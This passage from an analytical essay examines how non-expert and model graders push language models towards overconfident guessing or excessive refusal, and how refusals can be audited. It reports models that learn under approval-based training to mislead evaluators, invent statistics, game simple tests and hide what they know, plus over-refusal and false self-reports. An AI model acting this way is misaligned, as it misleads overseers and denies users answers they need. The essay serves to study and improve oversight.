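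A bigger penalty can make up for missed errors only if the grader never rejects a right answer. At d = 25%, a penalty of 39 would then restore the 90% threshold. But if the grader rejects one right answer in 20, a model that is certain and correct earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 39 = −1 on average, so it would do better to decline everything.

### How many errors graders miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how a reply's tone affects the errors people notice. They had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers, told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, marked each reply for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The last column divides the crowdworkers' error rate by the researchers'.

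| Instructed tone | Replies with factual errors, by crowdworkers | By the authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The ratio is a rough estimate of d. The crowdworkers and the authors may have flagged different replies, and the authors' percentages fit samples of about 50 to 60 replies for each tone. But if d is near 9% for confident prose, guessing always scores better than declining at a penalty of 3 or even 9. The crowdworkers saw the fewest errors in the authoritative replies, although those replies contained the most.

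Refusals are much easier to see than factual errors. Annotators agreed more closely on whether a reply was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). When a separate group gave each reply an overall score, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other fault, including factual errors.

More time and a search engine do not always help non-experts. GPQA contains 448 four-option questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right after an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access, compared with 25% for guessing. People with or working towards a PhD in the field got 65%.

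Suppose such a non-expert grades a model by working out the answer and rejecting any reply that differs. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, they reject 78% of wrong answers and 66% of right ones. With a penalty of 1 for a rejected answer, a model that is certain and correct would earn 0.34 − 0.66 = −0.32, so it should decline. If the expert graded the same way, it would earn 0.30. Non-experts can teach a model to guess by trusting fluent answers, or to refuse by distrusting whatever they can't confirm.

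GPQA is an extreme case because its questions were chosen to be hard to answer by searching. The dose of hemin, by contrast, is in published guidelines, and searching worked well for the people without AI in Kim and colleagues' experiment. So lay graders can look up some specialist facts, but a developer can't assume that half an hour online will let them grade as well as an expert.

### Graders that mark down doubt

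A hedge signals that an answer may be wrong, so rewarding a model for approval can discourage hedging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed only on an AI partner's wrong turns. People accepted 59% of these turns without a hedge and 34% with one, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. The hedges helped people reject wrong turns, but a model rewarded for acceptance would lose that reward on about four in ten of the errors people would otherwise have accepted. When the AI placed the hedges itself, based on its own uncertainty, the drop in acceptance was smaller and could have been due to chance.

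Reward models have learned to penalise expressions of doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". The openings contained no answer, so the score could reflect only the wording. Openings that expressed neither certainty nor doubt scored 4.03 on average, those that expressed certainty 0.82 and those that expressed doubt −1.86.

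In the human preference data behind that reward model, the difference was much smaller. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0% of the texts that people rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters disliked doubt but did not favor certainty. A model can satisfy them by stating a guess without expressing either. In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on such plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements beginning with "I'm certain".

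Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models have a similar preference for higher confidence scores. They attached a random score to two copies of the same answer, 7 to 10 on one and 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. This preference would reward a model for stating 90% confidence whatever its real chance of being right, whereas the Brier score rewards confidence that matches that chance.

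### Training on approval

The detection rate d also changes during training, because a model gets more reward when its errors are harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on human judgements of such arguments, and another with one based on general chatbot preferences. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

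Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run it. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training across the three setups, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

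The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers. The last two columns apply the threshold formula with a penalty of 3, for which the intended threshold is 75%.

| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Implied threshold, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41% | 65% | 58% | 28% |
| Reading, general preferences | 47% | 70% | 53% | 16% |
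| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% | 64% | 52% |

These thresholds are illustrative, since the models could not abstain and the formula assumes that evaluators accept every right answer. But they show how the problem can reinforce itself, because training on approval makes errors harder to catch, which lowers the threshold for guessing in the next round. In the first setup, evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance.

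The evaluators made an effort throughout. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models' answers improved and misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward probably caused the problem.

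### Evidence from newer models and graders

The models in these experiments are several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier for a lay grader to find.

Model graders have a similar weakness. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that they are better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. When a grader answered the question first and used its own answer as a reference, it caught many more errors on questions it could answer correctly, but it could penalise right answers on questions it got wrong. A grader that has never learned the hemin dose therefore can't replace a pharmacist, and one that has learned the same wrong dose as the model it grades will confidently approve the error.

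Specialist writing is even harder to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that professional-sounding answers to the qualifying exam for the Polish National Board of Appeal could hide serious errors in legal reasoning, and that a model grader's marks differed substantially from those of human assessors. This difference makes the model grader's marks a poor basis for a reward, though it does not prove that the grader was too generous.

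In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small coding models to say whether a Python function was correct. The answer "correct" was never checked and always earned a fixed reward, even for a faulty function. The answer "buggy" earned a reward only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. When "buggy" earned too little on average, the models learned to call most faulty functions correct. When it earned more on average than "correct", no run ended that way.

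The same collapse occurred on logic puzzles, but a simple classifier fitted to one model's internal activity before training could still recover the right verdict afterwards. The model had kept the information while learning to output something else. A model trained by a grader that is too easily convinced might likewise still encode uncertainty about a dose but state the dose flatly instead of abstaining.

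### When refusal becomes the safe reply

Graders without expertise can't recognize over-abstention any more than they can recognize errors. A grader who can't tell whether a dose is right also can't tell whether a model that declined to give one would have got it right. This is a problem if a developer who knows about these biases tells graders to reward humility.

In the undetected-error model, rewarding humility means raising a, the reward for abstaining. If L = 3 and graders catch one error in five, setting a to 0.8 restores the intended 75% threshold. But d, the share of errors graders catch, varies between subjects, so the same reward has a different effect in each.

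| Errors the grader catches | Threshold with a = 0 | Threshold with a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 95% |
| 20% | 0% | 75% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% |

Graders without expertise notice errors more often on everyday questions than on obscure ones, so their rewards train the model to be most cautious about everyday questions and to guess most freely about obscure ones. A doctor using the model needs nearly the opposite. If graders give "I don't know" full credit, refusing becomes the model's safest response whenever they might find fault with an answer.

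Bottman and Oblomkov also tested a guaranteed reward for "I don't know" on school mathematics. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model got about 70% of the problems right before training. When the guaranteed reward was high enough relative to the average reward for answering, the trained model attempted no more than a fifth of them. Rewarding bug reports too highly also caused problems in the coding experiment. When the average reward for reporting a bug was three times that for the unchecked verdict, the two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

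Liang and colleagues could penalise wrongful refusals because they knew which problems were answerable. A full-point penalty led to fewer wrongful refusals and higher accuracy than a half-point penalty. A lay grader doesn't know which questions about porphyria are answerable.

Instructions can also have a larger effect than intended. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites one experiment in which an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama 3 8B stop answering most questions, and another in which an instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty for errors. Both experiments instructed the models answering the questions, not graders. Graders told to value humility might overreact in the same way, but that is an inference. The case for this bias rests more on the payoffs than on direct tests.

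### What would count against the mechanism

Graders may prefer guesses to refusals because they don't notice the errors in the guesses. If so, the preference should disappear when they can see the errors, but the evidence on this is mixed.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave graders the reference answer and asked whether a reply was correct, with and without phrases such as "I'm not sure". Human graders were about equally accurate on plain replies (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%), though the test used only 100 questions. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95% to 48%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly. Some model graders therefore penalize hedging even when they have the reference answer. Part of the drop may come from hedges that read like refusals,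 such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but".

People can also prefer an answer they distrust to a refusal. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 replies each, written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, yet were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Bare refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a short reason raised the score to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no clear difference when refusals were twice as common. A model trained to maximise these satisfaction ratings should never decline, however unlikely it is to be right.

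This finding weakens the claim that undetected errors are the whole explanation, but doesn't refute it. The participants only suspected that the false answers were false, and they had nothing to lose by accepting them. The questions were also general. Refusals did not lower people's ratings of the system as a whole, so a developer who collects one rating per conversation might see a smaller penalty than one who collects a rating per reply.

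The "experts" in the study by Hosking and colleagues were the paper's authors checking facts, so their results do not settle what specialists prefer. A better test would ask pharmacists and lay people to rank the same right doses, wrong doses and refusals, all equally well written. The undetected-error model predicts that pharmacists will rank a refusal above a wrong dose but lay people will not. If pharmacists also chose a dose they knew to be wrong over "I don't know", the cause would be a dislike of refusals, which hiring expert graders would not remove.

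## Checking a refusal without knowing the answer

Graders without expertise need help to judge refusals, and the first step is to define what would justify one.

A refusal is warranted if the model's chance of answering correctly is below the answer threshold. If that chance is 60%, refusing is warranted for the doctor, whose threshold is 90%, but not for the student, whose threshold is 50%. If the model were forced to answer the doctor, it would still be right six times in ten, so one correct forced answer doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake.

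*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses "rejection precision", the share of declined questions that the model answered wrongly before it could abstain. In the opening example, Model B would have got 34 of its 40 declined questions wrong, so its rejection precision is 85%. The measure needs no threshold and is easy to compute, but it penalizes justified caution. A model that declines 100 questions, each with a 60% chance of a right answer, scores about 40%, even though every refusal is warranted at a threshold of 90%.

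The grader has neither the true answer nor the answer the model would have given. The table groups the main methods by which of these they supply.

| | The model's answer comes to light | The model's answer stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer is available | Expert-written questions plus a forced answer; sealed forecasts, once the outcome arrives | Expert-written questions alone |
| The true answer is not available | Repeated forced answers, which critique, debate or peer prediction can help to judge | Stated reasons; the model's reports about itself |

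### Planting questions with known answers

A developer can ask experts to write questions with known answers, then mix these in with ordinary questions. If the model declines a pharmacist's question about the dose of hemin, the developer has the correct answer but can't tell from the refusal whether the model would have given it. To find out, the developer also has to make the model answer the question.

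*MARO* (2026) tested systems that answer questions from Korean policy reports. In one run, a system with a strict instruction to refuse when it lacked support declined all 10 unanswerable questions, but also 18 of the 90 answerable ones. In about half of those 18 refusals, the system had retrieved a passage that supported an answer, so refusing was probably unwarranted. In the rest, its search had failed to find such a passage, so it might well have answered wrongly, and declining may have been the right decision.

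The small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Eighteen refusals out of 90 is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Ten correct refusals out of 10 is consistent with a true rate as low as about 70%.

Suppose a developer expects 5% of refusals to be unwarranted. To estimate a rate r to within a margin e with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r)/e²

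refusals. Only the planted questions that the model declines count towards this total.

| Margin around 5% | Refusals needed | Planted questions, if the model declines 40% |
|---|---|---|
| ± 1 point | 1,825 | about 4,560 |
| ± 2 points | 457 | about 1,140 |
| ± 3 points | 203 | about 510 |

If a pharmacist takes ten minutes to write and check each question, a margin of 2 points requires 190 hours of work. Showing only that the rate is below 5% takes fewer questions. As with the error rates discussed earlier, 59 refusals are enough if none is unwarranted. But good models would often fail that test. If 2% of a model's refusals are unwarranted, it has only a 30% chance of passing.

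A developer can get two tests from each multiple-choice question by asking it once as written and once with the right option removed, as Wilcox and colleagues did with their Arctic questions. A model that declines everything does badly on the original version, and a model that never declines does badly on the altered one. The method does not suit open questions, such as a question about a dose.

*AbstentionBench* also labels in advance which questions call for a refusal. It found that models' precision was generally high, meaning that most refusals came on those questions. But such labels cannot show whether a model that declined an answerable question knew the answer.

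The developer has to identify refusals before judging them, and this can be difficult. In *MARO*, a model judge agreed with people about whether a reply was a refusal in only 45 of 80 cases, while a fixed set of rules agreed in 67. One system seemed to decline unanswerable questions correctly if hedged replies counted as refusals, but seemed to answer those questions without support if hedged replies did not count.

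Like calibration sets, planted questions can mislead if they differ from real ones. A pharmacist writing planted questions tends to make them clear and complete, while a doctor asking a real question on a ward may leave out many of the details.

### Making the model answer after it declines

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested refusals in 16 models by asking short factual questions in two runs. In the first run, the models could decline. The second run repeated only the declined questions, with an instruction to answer them all. The researchers marked the answers from both runs against a key.

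They used these counts to estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The index is 0 for random refusals and 1 for a perfect ordering. Model B scores about 0.75 by their formula. Five open models averaged 0.48 on questions from Wikipedia.

Telling a model to be more or less cautious changed how often it refused but had little effect on the index. Across four such instructions, the refusal rate typically varied by 39% of its average and the index by only 9%. The instructions therefore mostly shifted the model's threshold for refusing, without helping it choose which questions to decline. Accuracy was also a poor guide to the index, explaining only about a quarter of the differences between models.

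Forced answers have produced very different results in other tests. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained one model to search for documents and another to answer from them or decline. With Qwen3-8B, the answering model was right on 11% of the questions it had declined when forced to answer them, compared with 54% of the questions it chose to answer. If a refusal is warranted when the model has less than a 90% chance of being right, at least about 88% of the refusals were warranted. Had more than about 12% been unwarranted, those questions alone would have pushed the average above 11%.

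The refusals in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* were much less justified. When true-or-false logic problems included "Unknown" as an option, three models from 2026 chose it about a third of the time. The researchers then removed the option and repeated the problems where the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about a third of these cases. In about 41% of the "Unknown" responses, the model's written reasoning had already reached the right answer. On medical exam questions, however, the models chose "Unknown" at most 2.5% of the time.

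All these tests used an answer key, but some refusals can be justified without one by making the model answer the same question repeatedly. If a question has a single right answer, the model can't give it more often than it gives its most common answer. Suppose the model declines the hemin question and then, when forced to answer ten times, says 3 milligrams five times, 10 milligrams three times and 1 milligram twice. Whichever dose is right, the model gives it at most about half the time, so the refusal was warranted at a 90% threshold. A model that gave one dose 90% of the time would give it five times or fewer in only about one of every 600 sets of ten answers.

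This applies to an assistant that gives a single reply. An assistant that took ten samples and reported the most common dose could be right more often than any single sample, so the developer would have to force answers from the whole system.

High agreement is harder to interpret because a model can repeat the same error. If nine of the ten replies give 3–4 milligrams, the model probably knows the dose and should have given it. If nine give 10 milligrams, which is an overdose, the model was right to refuse. Semantic entropy also misses confident errors like this one. An expert therefore still has to check the answers that are consistent, but can skip the rest.

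Ten replies also give only a rough estimate. A model with an 80% chance of being right will get at least nine out of ten right 38% of the time, so it could easily seem to meet a 90% threshold. More samples make the estimate more precise but take more computing time. The developer should leave safety refusals out of this test and keep the forced answers in a log that users cannot see.

An instruction to answer everything may also change the model's answers. Using its answers from before abstention training avoids that instruction, but the training may have changed the answers too. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* counts such changes separately, as wrong answers that become right and right answers that become wrong.

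### Reasons that a grader can check

A lay grader can check a refusal such as "You haven't given the patient's weight" by reading the question, but can't check "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* relies on this kind of explanation and rewards a model for naming what is missing. Liang and colleagues describe a problem that asks for x² + y but never defines y. A model may decline for the wrong reason, saying that x is unclear when it is adequately defined. A test that counts only refusals would mark that reply as correct.

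The table shows how often models declined unanswerable questions in their test, and how often they named the actual fault when they declined.

| Model | Declined | Named the fault, of those declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 89% |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 68% | 81% |

Qwen2.5 7B declined almost as often as DeepSeek-R1 but hardly ever gave the right reason. With five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, it both declined and named the fault on 37% of all unanswerable questions, up from 2%, although it declined no more often than before.

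The model that marked these explanations compared them with references that DeepSeek-V3 had written, so the researchers needed to know which questions were faulty. A person can check a refusal without a reference when the fault is visible, and the refusal can even demonstrate it. For example, a refusal can point out that a question about a hemin dose omits the patient's weight. At 3 milligrams per kilogram, a patient who weighs 50 kilograms needs 150 milligrams and one who weighs 80 needs 240, so a reader can confirm by multiplying that the question has no single answer.

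Nothing a model writes can prove that it doesn't know a dose, even though giving the correct dose would prove that it does. A model could also claim not to know an answer that it does know, so refusal rates alone don't show whether its refusals reflect gaps in its knowledge.

A model's stated reason for refusing can be false even when the model has no motive to mislead. When asked in the "Unknown" experiment whether they had declined because they were incapable or because the problem was unanswerable, the models answered that the problem was unanswerable in 95–100% of cases, although they got most of the same problems right once "Unknown" was no longer an option. A grader who accepted "nobody could answer this" would therefore have approved many unwarranted refusals. It is better to ask for a reason that a search could refute. For example, if the assistant says that no guideline gives a dose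 of hemin, a grader can refute that by finding one that does.

### Scoring sealed forecasts when the outcome arrives

Some questions have no answer yet but will have one soon. For example, a doctor might ask whether a patient's sodium level will be back to normal by Friday. If the assistant declines, software can prompt it for a sealed forecast, which is a yes or no with a probability of being right. On Friday the laboratory supplies the answer without an expert's help.

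A single outcome is weak evidence about one refusal, but a few hundred can show whether the assistant's threshold is right. Suppose it declined 200 specialist questions with a stated confidence of about 30%, and 170 of its sealed answers turned out to be right. Its real chance of being right was about 85%, so at a threshold of 75%, most of these refusals were unwarranted because its stated confidence was too low.

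Scoring the forecasts also penalizes feigned ignorance. Under the Brier score, a model with an 85% chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.13 if it forecasts 85% and 0.43 if it forecasts 30%. This works only if the forecast's score counts in training and the model doesn't gain more reward from refusing than it loses on the forecast.

Delayed scoring has an unexpected advantage for refusals because the doctor doesn't see the sealed forecast. If the assistant shared its forecast, the doctor might act on it and change the result. The main drawbacks are the wait and the narrow range of suitable questions, such as those about test results, court judgments and equipment failures. The method can't be used to check the dose of hemin, which somebody has to look up.

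### Critique, debate and proofs for a weaker judge

If no later outcome will show whether an answer was right and experts are scarce, a lay grader has to judge the answer the model was forced to give. Researchers have developed several ways to help a weaker judge, but the experiments below tested them only on answers. To apply them to refusals, a developer would first make the model answer the question it refused, then ask the judge whether that answer was good enough to give.

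In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a programming or logic problem and defend its solution, while a critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic improved the judgements. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7–10 percentage points lower than without the critic, and they rejected about as many right ones.

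In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of checking it. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. If the sealed dose is 10 milligrams of hemin per kilogram, a critic might reply that a drug reference lists a maximum of 6, which the grader can look up. This won't help if the critic has also learned the wrong dose.

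An improvement of this size would help graders who overlook errors, but not enough. In the earlier model of undetected errors, with a penalty of 3, catching 60% of wrong answers instead of half raises the threshold from 50% to 58%, still well below the intended 75%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on non-experts, collecting 507 judgements over five experiments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

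| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, one adviser arguing for one side | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate helped people more reliably than it helped models, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 may have been chance. The experimenters arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, which explains why people did no better than guessing at first. After a debate they still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time, far too often for grading doses. People who felt highly confident after the debate were more often right, so a developer could accept their verdicts and send the other questions to an expert.

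The lone adviser is the closest match to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept an answer usually hears from one model. In an earlier experiment with human advisers, judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An assistant that argues for its own refusal would put the grader in the same position as those judges.

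Another approach is to have a model write proofs that a weaker checker can verify. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines a model's proofs as checkable if some checker accepts them whenever the answer is right and rejects every possible proof of a wrong answer. The method leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a translator to rewrite its solution as a checkable proof of the same answer. This suits mathematics better than drug doses, since the dose of hemin can't be derived from first principles. For doses, the nearest equivalent is a citation that the grader can open.

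A hospital can test whether any of these aids works for its own graders. In a design called sandwiching, which Elasky and colleagues trace to a 2021 proposal, non-experts supervise a model with some assistance, and experts then score the result. Medical secretaries could mark 200 refusals as warranted or unwarranted after reading the forced answers and critiques, and pharmacists would then mark the same 200 independently. If the two groups agreed on 190, the hospital could let the secretaries mark the next 2,000, but if they agreed on only 120, it would know not to use the secretaries' marks as a reward. The experiment by Carro and colleagues resembles this design, with a prepared set of true statements in place of the experts.

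### Scoring replies against each other

Peer prediction needs neither an expert nor a competent judge. It rewards a reply for helping to predict what other models say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small model as the predictor. It estimates the probability of another model's answer, first without and then with the reply being scored. The score is

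ln P(other answer, given the reply) − ln P(other answer).

Suppose another model answers that the dose of hemin is 3–4 milligrams, and the predictor initially gives that answer a probability of 0.2. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Reply being scored | Probability of the other answer afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "3–4 milligrams" | 0.6 | +1.10 |
| "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0 |
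| "10 milligrams" | 0.1 | −0.69 |

The scores have the same order as the ternary reward, although nobody supplied the true dose. A model that could give the correct dose but declines loses the 1.10 it could have earned, so the method discourages unwarranted refusals. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest, informative answers are an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium yields higher scores on average. The proof assumes that all the models share the same prior expectations, though a second theorem relaxes this assumption for large and varied groups.

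In their main experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, then retrained it with peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even with a predictor of only 135 million parameters. Model judges with 135 million and 7 billion parameters both did worse. Scoring 37,000 questions with peer prediction took 20–80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10–30 for a model judge.

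The method is less promising for specialist facts. A model's average score correlated with its accuracy at 0.80 across mathematics topics, but at only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The researchers say the method works better on reasoning than on knowledge, and giving a correct drug dose depends on knowledge. If several models have learned the same outdated dose, their answers predict each other well and all earn a reward. In one experiment with four models, the scores favoured deception once at least half the models were deceptive.

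These experiments did not test what happens when the other model also declines. In that case, "I don't know" can become a good prediction of its reply and earn a positive score. That would be reasonable if both models lack the answer because the question is hard, but it would be a problem if both had picked up the same habit of declining questions about doses. A developer who wants to use peer prediction on refusals should force all the models to answer first.

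### Asking the model to report its own shortfalls

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described training models to follow their main answer with a confession reporting whether they fell short. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), honest confessions were rewarded separately from the task, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. The separation matters because a model that lost reward by admitting a fault would learn not to admit faults.

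After a refusal, the assistant could write a similar report saying whether it had a candidate answer, how sure it was and why it withheld the answer. The developer would reward the report for matching the forced answers and leave the reward for the refusal unchanged. OpenAI's confessions concerned misbehaviour, so it is unclear whether such reports would work for refusals.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found that this kind of honesty can be unstable when training does not reward it. They trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, changing only the random choices. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Even a change in how the computer rounded numbers could alter the result.

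A penalty that kept the model close to its starting behaviour on failed attempts roughly halved this variation, but the model also solved fewer puzzles. Feng and colleagues say that rewarding admissions directly is the simplest remedy, as long as the model still makes some, because a reward can't strengthen a behaviour that no longer occurs.

Without such training, a model's general statements about itself are of little use. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in described situations, and their answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The answers also understated the models' harmful behaviour. A developer will therefore learn little by asking an assistant whether it declines too often.

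Models can also admit to faults they weren't trained to have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four such faults, including inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5% of them. Some of these admissions may have been accurate, since ordinary models do invent citations. But a model's claim that it knew a dose but withheld it needs checking as much as the refusal did.

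### An audit for a medical assistant

A hospital can combine the methods that take the least work, so that pharmacists review only the refusals that nobody else can settle. Suppose it has chosen a threshold of 90% and wants to know how many of last month's refusals were unwarranted. The numbers at each step are invented, but they show how quickly the work shrinks.

1. Draw 300 refusals at random, leaving out safety refusals. Have a person confirm that each one is a refusal and not a hedged answer.
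2. Check the stated reasons. If the assistant said that the patient's weight was missing, a clerk can read the question and confirm it. This settles 50 refusals as warranted and leaves 250.
3. Force ten answers to each remaining question, using several wordings, in a log that no doctor or patient can see. If no answer appears at least seven times, count the refusal as warranted. A model with a 90% chance of being right would fall below seven only about 1% of the time. This settles another 190 and leaves 60.
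4. Force 40 more answers to each of the 60. Keep the questions on which the assistant gives the same answer at least 90% of the time. Suppose 35 remain.
5. Have a pharmacist look up those 35 answers. If 18 are right, those refusals were unwarranted. The other 17 are confident errors that the assistant was right to withhold.

The estimate is 18 out of 300, or 6%, with a plausible range of about 4–9%. The assistant has to produce 4,900 extra replies, but at ten minutes per question the pharmacist needs only about six hours. Finding the rate to within 3 percentage points from planted questions alone would take about 85 hours.

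A small set of planted questions is still useful for checking updates. Pharmacists could write 100 questions that the current assistant answers correctly every time, and software could repeat them whenever the developer changes the model. If the new version declined 5% of such questions, the chance that it would answer all 100 would be less than 1%. The answers would also show whether the new version had started to give wrong doses. The pharmacists would need to revise the questions whenever a guideline changed.
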